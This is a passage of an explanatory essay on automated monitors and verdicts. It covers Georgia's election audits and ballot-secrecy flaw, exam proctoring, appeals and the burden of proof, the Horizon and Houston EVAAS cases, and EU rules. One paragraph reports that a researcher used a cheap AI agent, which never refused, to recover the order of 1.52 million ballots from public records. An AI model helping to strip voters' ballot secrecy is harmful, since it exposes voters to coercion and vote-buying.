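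Random checks also inconvenience honest people, though not necessarily by much. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 300 candidates would take 75 hours of examiners' time. The board should say before the exam that it may call anyone, so that being chosen does not look like an accusation. It should also decide in advance what to do if the sample reveals widespread cheating. Election officials can fall back on a full hand count, but an exam board may have to make everyone resit.

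If that risk is too high, the board can collect better evidence by holding the exam in a supervised room, where invigilators can check identities and search for hidden notes while the evidence still exists.

### Georgia's audits and the secret ballot

A company auditor can show a regulator an invoice with the customer's name on it, but election officials must not reveal how anyone voted. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Halderman and colleagues write that elections are unusually hard to secure partly because officials must convince the public of the result while keeping ballots secret.

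A 2026 law greatly expanded Georgia's risk-limiting audits. They must finish before certification, with a risk limit of at most 6 per cent in 2026 and 5 per cent from 2028 (Verified Voting, *Georgia Audit Laws*). WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported that state employees began the random draw after the November 2026 midterms by rolling 20 ten-sided dice.

Officials then audited 20 contests by comparing counts of whole batches of ballots with the machine totals. They examined 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, and 99.98 per cent of the votes they checked matched, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Counting whole batches takes more work than drawing single ballots, but it doesn't require a machine record of each ballot.

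Georgia had also checked images of all 2,081,900 ballot cards from its May primary. It found 159 discrepancies, and Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said the check proved the outcome, according to his office's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). But the scanners make those images, and hacked scanner software could in principle change them to match a false count. A much smaller hand check of the paper protects against this because it doesn't rely on the images.

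The scanners also create an electronic record of the votes on each ballot. People can use these records to count the votes themselves, but nobody should be able to tell whose ballot is whose. In 2022 researchers disclosed that a flaw in scanners made by Dominion Voting Systems, now called Liberty Vote, could reveal the order in which people had cast their ballots. The company had a certified fix by March 2023, but Georgia did not install it statewide.

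*An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Springer) describes how a Princeton researcher with no background in election security used a $20 AI agent to recover the order in which ballots were cast in the May primary. Within hours, he had the order for 1.52 million ballots, which was 98.9 per cent of those cast in person in 114 of the 139 counties he examined. He used only public records, and the agent never refused to help.

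Linking a ballot to a voter's name takes more than knowing the order. Springer did it for more than 2,200 voters in two counties, with what the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) called fair certainty, and he says he could repeat it in any affected county. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office replied that the matching still involved a fair amount of guessing.

It is hard to measure who is right because there is no official list of how people voted, but one voter has confirmed a match. In *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* (Glover, 2026), a law student recounts how a stranger, with the student's written consent, correctly named every candidate he had chosen in the primary. This shows that a ballot's secrecy can fail completely, but not how often such matches are accurate.

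The flaw cannot change votes, but it could let an employer, a relative or a vote-buyer check whether somebody had voted as instructed. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reports Sterling's argument that mail ballots would be an easier way to buy or coerce votes. That may be so, but a person who votes at a polling station has good reason to expect secrecy, even from their family.

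### Georgia restricts the records

The secretary of state's office mainly responded by limiting what the public could see. In July it told counties to remove some of the data that Springer had used. It later had them send certain records requests to the state, which would black out sensitive details or withhold the documents. It was also working with a vendor to scramble the records' order before publication.

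Ben Adida, founder of the election technology non-profit VotingWorks, told Georgia's State Election Board that blacking out the identifying numbers would "substantially" address the ballot secrecy flaw, according to Bot Mutiny's *Georgia Election Board Meets on AI Ballot Secrecy Flaw* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting. Marilyn Marks, head of the Coalition for Good Governance, an election transparency group, objected that insiders and vendors would still have the information. She wanted the machines to stop recording it.

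Restricting the records protects voters from outsiders, and Georgia's batch audits can continue because they compare totals. But voters must then rely on officials to guard the originals, and officials can't recall copies that people obtained earlier.

Installing the corrected software would fix the cause. State officials had estimated that sending technicians to upgrade the machines would cost $15 million, and said there was too little time before November. They also blamed the legislature for not providing money. A spokesperson said the office had sought help for three years, but AJC reported that the office had not asked for upgrade money in 2026.

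In August, the State Election Board rejected a rule that would have forced an update by mid-September, partly because some members doubted their power to impose it. On 1 October, less than two weeks before early voting, a divided board voted to require the update. According to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026), the resolution also called for copies of the system's hard drives to go to the board and federal agencies, including the Justice Department. Those copies could well include records that the state was trying to keep private.

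The Georgia Republican Party and the Republican National Committee proposed shuffling the paper ballots at polling stations before scanning them. Two Republican members of Georgia's election board criticised the idea at a meeting, and the board did not immediately adopt it, according to Thanawala (2026), in *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan*. One of them, Janelle King, worried about retraining staff so late and about ballots falling out during the shuffle.

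Despite Georgia's trouble, publishing detailed results need not always expose voters. *The Still Secret Ballot* (2023) argues that it reduces privacy only slightly, and many other places that use the same scanners have installed the correction. Glover wrote in November that he did not know whether the new instructions had restored secrecy in Georgia in time for the midterms.

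## How can a person contest a monitor's verdict, and who answers for a wrong one?

An audit can confirm that the right candidate won an election even if officials wrongly rejected some people's ballots. Those voters still need a way to challenge the decisions in their own cases, as do students accused of cheating and claimants accused of fraud. Contestability is the practical ability to see the case against you, answer it and have someone decide it again in time for a correction to matter. Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong and bear the consequences.

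Most institutions offer some kind of appeal, but it may be useless in practice. In January 2026 a New York judge threw out a university's finding that a student had used AI, partly because the official who found against him had also ruled on his appeal. The European Union has created a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI systems, but has postponed most of its rules for those systems until December 2027.

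### What a usable appeal needs

The accused person first has to learn of the accusation. Michigan's unemployment agency failed at this step when it sent questions to accounts that people no longer checked. A proper notice reaches the person and states the possible penalty and the deadline for a reply.

The notice also needs reasons specific to the case. A candidate can't answer "your suspicion level was 71". If the notice says they looked left for 40 seconds, starting 32 minutes into the exam, they can reply that the clock was on that wall. An exam board can give such reasons even if nobody can explain how a neural network produced the 71, because its decision should rest on what happened in the exam and not on the score.

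The candidate then needs the evidence itself (here, the recording) and the monitor's known error rates. Someone who did not rely on the flag should review the case afresh and have the power to overturn the first decision.

An appeal has to be decided before the harm is done. West Bengal voted while millions of appeals were still waiting. If an institution can't decide quickly, it can sometimes delay the penalty. An election office can keep a disputed ballot envelope sealed until the voter has replied, and a university can let an accused student stay on the course until it rules.

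When an appeal succeeds, the institution should also check other cases for the same mistake. If a candidate was flagged for silence because the software could not use the microphone on one laptop model, the board should clear everyone flagged for that reason, including those who never appealed.

### A score of 100 per cent at Adelphi

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. A tutor from the university's support programme for autistic students had helped him. His professor ran the essay through Turnitin, which uses a trained model to detect AI-written text, and got an AI score of 100 per cent. The professor gave the essay zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0 per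 cent, and he submitted the results.

The university's academic integrity officer found a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to examine the file and reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer denied the appeal two days later.

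In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the university's finding against Newby and ordered it to clear his record. New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline, but they will overturn a decision that has no rational basis or breaks the university's own rules. Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored his detector results and made the appeal meaningless by leaving it to the original decision-maker.

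An official who accepted Turnitin's result needed a reason to disregard the other two detectors, which both gave scores of 0 per cent. Those scores do not prove innocence, since those detectors make mistakes too. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text it classifies as AI-written, not the probability that a student cheated. The ruling does not establish whether Newby used AI or how accurate Turnitin is.

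Fair procedure can protect a university as well as its students. In 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a lawsuit by Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota had expelled over alleged AI use in an exam. According to the law firm Steptoe, Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal. His professor had relied on differences between the exam answers and Yang's earlier writing, and on ideas that the class had not covered, rather than on a detector. In *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, the law firm LCW concludes from Newby's case that somebody who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal.

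### When the accused must disprove a score

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. This matters a lot when most flags are false, because many innocent people cannot prove they did nothing wrong. For example, a student who wrote an essay in one sitting may have no drafts to show.

In the earlier exam example, the software flagged 90 cheats and 495 honest candidates. Suppose the board must prove each case, and it finds good evidence against 60 of the cheats but also wrongly convicts five honest candidates. If the candidates must prove their innocence instead, and 80 per cent of the honest ones succeed, the board wrongly convicts the other 99, along with perhaps 80 of the cheats.

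| | Board must prove cheating | Candidate must prove innocence |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheats found guilty** | 60 | 80 |
| **Honest candidates found guilty** | 5 | 99 |
| **Share of guilty findings that are correct** | 92% | 45% |

Moving the burden of proof to the candidates catches 20 more cheats but condemns 94 more honest people. If the software had flagged only ten honest candidates, the same rule would have condemned two of them. An institution that makes people disprove a monitor's flags therefore does more harm when the monitor is less precise.

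Students who expect to have to prove their innocence change how they work. The Miami Herald's *Inside college AI cheating wars* (June 2026) describes a student who wrote every paper in Google Docs so that the version history would show each edit. Another lost half his marks on a mathematics assignment because his explanations were unusually detailed, and now makes his work look "a little bit more careless". These precautions take up honest students' time and don't reliably identify cheats, who can retype an AI's answer.

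Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs academic integrity at the University of California, San Diego, objects to the phrase "falsely accused". She told the newspaper that the hundreds of accused students she had met did not describe themselves that way, and that students who use the phrase may mean that a university lacked a proper procedure or did not follow it. Her experience is a reason not to assume that most accusations at American universities are false, but it can't establish how many are, because some innocent students may accept a small penalty to avoid a long dispute.

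The way European discrimination law divides the burden of proof suits disputes about software. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio's face detection had repeatedly failed to find her face during exams in 2020 and that she had to shine a lamp on herself. She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not legally binding. In December 2022 it decided that she had produced enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to show that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour.

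In October 2023 the Institute accepted the university's rebuttal and found no discrimination in its use of the software, though it criticised how the university had handled Pocornie's complaint. But the shift in the burden of proof had forced the university to produce evidence about the software, which it could get far more easily than a student could.

An institution may need data on ethnicity to test for such bias, and European law strictly protects that data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now lets suppliers and users of AI process it to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The regulation does not create a new duty to test for bias.

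### The presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office prosecuted people using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. The system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, was an ordinary program, not a trained model. If Horizon reported a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office pursued the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system.

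Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office wanted this rule changed because a prosecution could fail over technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

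Most computers work most of the time, but a court sees only the cases in which the computer reported a problem, so the presumption is less reliable there than it seems. Suppose 12,000 branches each submit monthly accounts, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 14, half of the reported shortfalls are false, even though the software handles 99.99 per cent of accounts correctly.

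A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss, left the accused to prove otherwise, and withheld the material they needed to do so. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions.

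Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on changing it. Later that year, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reported that the presumption still applied and called for urgent reform, citing a newly revealed software fault in the courts' own computer system that had caused evidence to disappear or seem lost. The call for evidence has closed, but the ministry does not appear to have published an outcome, and the government that issued the call left office in 2026. The presumption therefore seems to remain in force.

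In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Harold Thimbleby accepts that presuming a computer is reliable speeds up cases, but he calls the presumption naive because an impressive computer can still be unreliable. Researchers at Probable Futures, a Northumbria University project, want prosecutors and software developers to have to prove that a system is reliable. They also want prosecutors to recognise that a system's errors can be important evidence for the defence.

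Such a rule could slow down ordinary trials if it applied to every text message and till receipt, so a court could limit it to evidence that a program generates by calculation or judgement, such as a shortfall, a voice match or a suspicion score. The rule also wouldn't stop a prosecutor from hiding known faults, as the Post Office did, so penalties for withholding evidence may be needed too. But the party that chose the software and holds its fault reports can test it far more easily than a defendant can.

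### Houston's secret teacher scores

Teachers in Houston, Texas, could not check the scores that put their jobs at risk. The school district used a statistical model called EVAAS, from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district wanted to dismiss most of the teachers the model rated ineffective. SAS kept its code and formulas secret, the district did not check the scores itself, and an expert working for the teachers could not reproduce the scores.

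The teachers' union sued, claiming that the district had denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes away something important such as a job. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss that claim. He reasoned that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including one that the model was too irrational to use.

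Correcting a score was also difficult. The district said that changing one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might alter other teachers' scores. The model's design therefore gave the district a reason to leave known mistakes uncorrected.

The case settled before trial in October 2017, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. Newby's challenge rested largely on Adelphi's own rules, but the Houston teachers could also rely on the Constitution because they worked for a public school system.

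### European law on automated decisions

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as trained models, so it would have applied to a system like Michigan's.

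Having somebody approve each verdict might not be enough for an institution to escape the rule through the word "solely", because of a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's ability to repay debts, and a woman whom a lender had refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

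That reasoning could also apply to exam software. If a university punishes nearly everyone whom a company's software flags, a student could argue that the flag was the real decision. However, the court was ruling on credit scores, and a university whose reviewers often dismiss flags would have a good argument that the reviewers make the decision.

In February 2025 the court ruled that a customer who failed an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of the check, which Dun & Bradstreet ran. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might help to say how different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which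 decides how much the customer may see.

### Which monitors does the EU AI Act cover?

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, "high-risk" systems must meet special requirements, including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Holistic AI's *Annex III* reproduces the list of high-risk uses, which includes monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and influencing how people vote. The list does not include company audits.

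The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the list to particular products.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Watching candidates during an exam, online or in a room | Yes |
| Checking submitted essays for plagiarism | No |
| Confirming a candidate's identity, if a person decides what happens next | Exempt |
| Recommending parties or candidates to voters | Yes |
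| Scanning and counting ballots | No |

The exam category would probably give little help to a European student in Newby's position, because a detector that reads a finished essay does not watch anyone during a test. The elections category covers attempts to persuade voters, not software that helps run the vote. So signature checks and voter-roll checks like West Bengal's seem to fall outside it, although people can lose their votes because of them. The guidelines also suggest that a program using only fixed rules may not count as AI.

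One proposed exemption would be easy to misuse. If a supervisor already suspects a student and asks an AI to confirm or deny the suspicion, the Commission would not treat the AI as high-risk, because it only improves on work a person has already done. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestion, so the AI's report could turn a vague suspicion into a formal case. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that education systems that profile students are always high-risk, since the tool in its example analyses a student's typing and mouse movements.

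Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a monitor may not flag a candidate for seeming nervous. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had set no formal timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

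### A right to explanation, with uncertain dates

The main duties for exam and benefits systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A monitor already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council extended this exemption to new copies of an existing model, which gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

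Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, significantly affects the person, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

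This right adds to the GDPR because it also applies when a decision is not solely automated. A student could ask for an explanation even if a teacher had reviewed the flag carefully. According to an article for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the new right might add little if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation, but it could still be useful. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since confirmed that the GDPR does contain such a right, so the new one matters most where a person made the final decision.

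It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It is not among the postponed parts of the Act, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems may limit it further. A student who asks for an explanation now could first face a dispute over whether Article 86 applies yet.

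An explanation is only one part of an appeal, and Article 86 does not itself require anyone to reconsider the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information in an explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, a university that wrote only "the software detected unusual eye movements" would not have explained enough.

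### Who pays for a wrong verdict?

When several parties contribute to a decision, the accused person can easily end up with nobody to hold responsible. The vendor can say that its software only raises flags. The institution can say that it bought a tested product and had people review the output, and the reviewer can say that they followed the procedure in the time available. All of them may be telling the truth.

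One remedy is to make the institution pay for every wrongful verdict, even if it was not careless. It chose the software, set the threshold and imposed the penalty, and the victim already knows whom to claim against. Suppose an exam board owed £5,000 to each of the 99 honest candidates condemned in the example above, or £495,000 in total. Spending an hour carefully reviewing each of the 585 flags, at £40 an hour, would cost £23,400, so the board would have a strong reason to pay for the review.

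The GDPR already goes some way towards strict responsibility, because an organisation that breaks its rules must compensate people for the damage unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. But a mistaken verdict does not always break those rules. Strict responsibility also has drawbacks. A public body pays with taxpayers' money, so the officials who made the mistake may not bear the cost. An institution that pays for false accusations but not for missed fraud may raise its threshold for accusing people until it catches hardly anyone. And compensation can't restore a vote once the election is over.

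Vendor liability would put pressure on the company that can fix a fault for all its customers at once. By mid-2025 British taxpayers had paid subpostmasters more than £1 billion in compensation, while Fujitsu had accepted only a moral obligation to contribute. But a vendor can't fairly answer for everything a customer does with its product. The vendor may not know if an election office sets an extreme threshold or a university treats a flag as proof.

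European law gives victims limited help against vendors. A revised product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require people to prove that the maker was careless. However, it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a cancelled exam result or a lost vote. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove.

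Some institutions could instead name an official who answers for the monitor, much as an audit partner answers for an audit. The official would have to explain the error rates, reply to complaints and stop the system if it went wrong, and would need enough control over it to do so. Registration officers in West Bengal signed the notices but had no control over the software or the deadline, so making them personally liable would have punished people who could not have prevented the mistakes.

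These remedies work better together. The institution could compensate victims first, so that they don't have to work out which party made the mistake, and then seek the money from the vendor if the software was at fault. California's State Bar, for example, sued its vendor after the failed exam of February 2025. Institutions would need to settle the vendor's liability in the contract, because a vendor has little reason to accept it once something has gone wrong. A named official with the power to switch off the monitor could also prevent some of the harm that compensation can't repair.

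### Would openness help cheats?

Vendors and exam boards object that people could use full disclosure to beat the monitor. If candidates knew that the software ignored glances shorter than three seconds, they could read their notes in shorter bursts. A fraudster who knew the amount above which an auditor's software flags invoices could keep fake ones below it. This is a serious objection to publishing every rule and threshold before an exam or audit.

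An accused exam candidate mainly needs the recording, the reasons in their own case and reliable error rates, none of which requires publishing the source code. If the dispute is about how the software works, a court or an independent expert can examine it in confidence, as the Court of Justice allowed in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In the Houston case, Judge Smith did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but he reasoned that if a public body can't give teachers fair procedure while relying on a secret algorithm, it should stop using the algorithm for those decisions.

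Even with limited disclosure, 585 candidates who each receive specific reasons can compare notes and work out some of the rules. An exam board may have to change the monitor's settings from time to time and accept that a few cheats will learn from the appeals. It can also rely more on random checks, such as short oral exams, which need no secrecy because nobody can predict whom the board will call.
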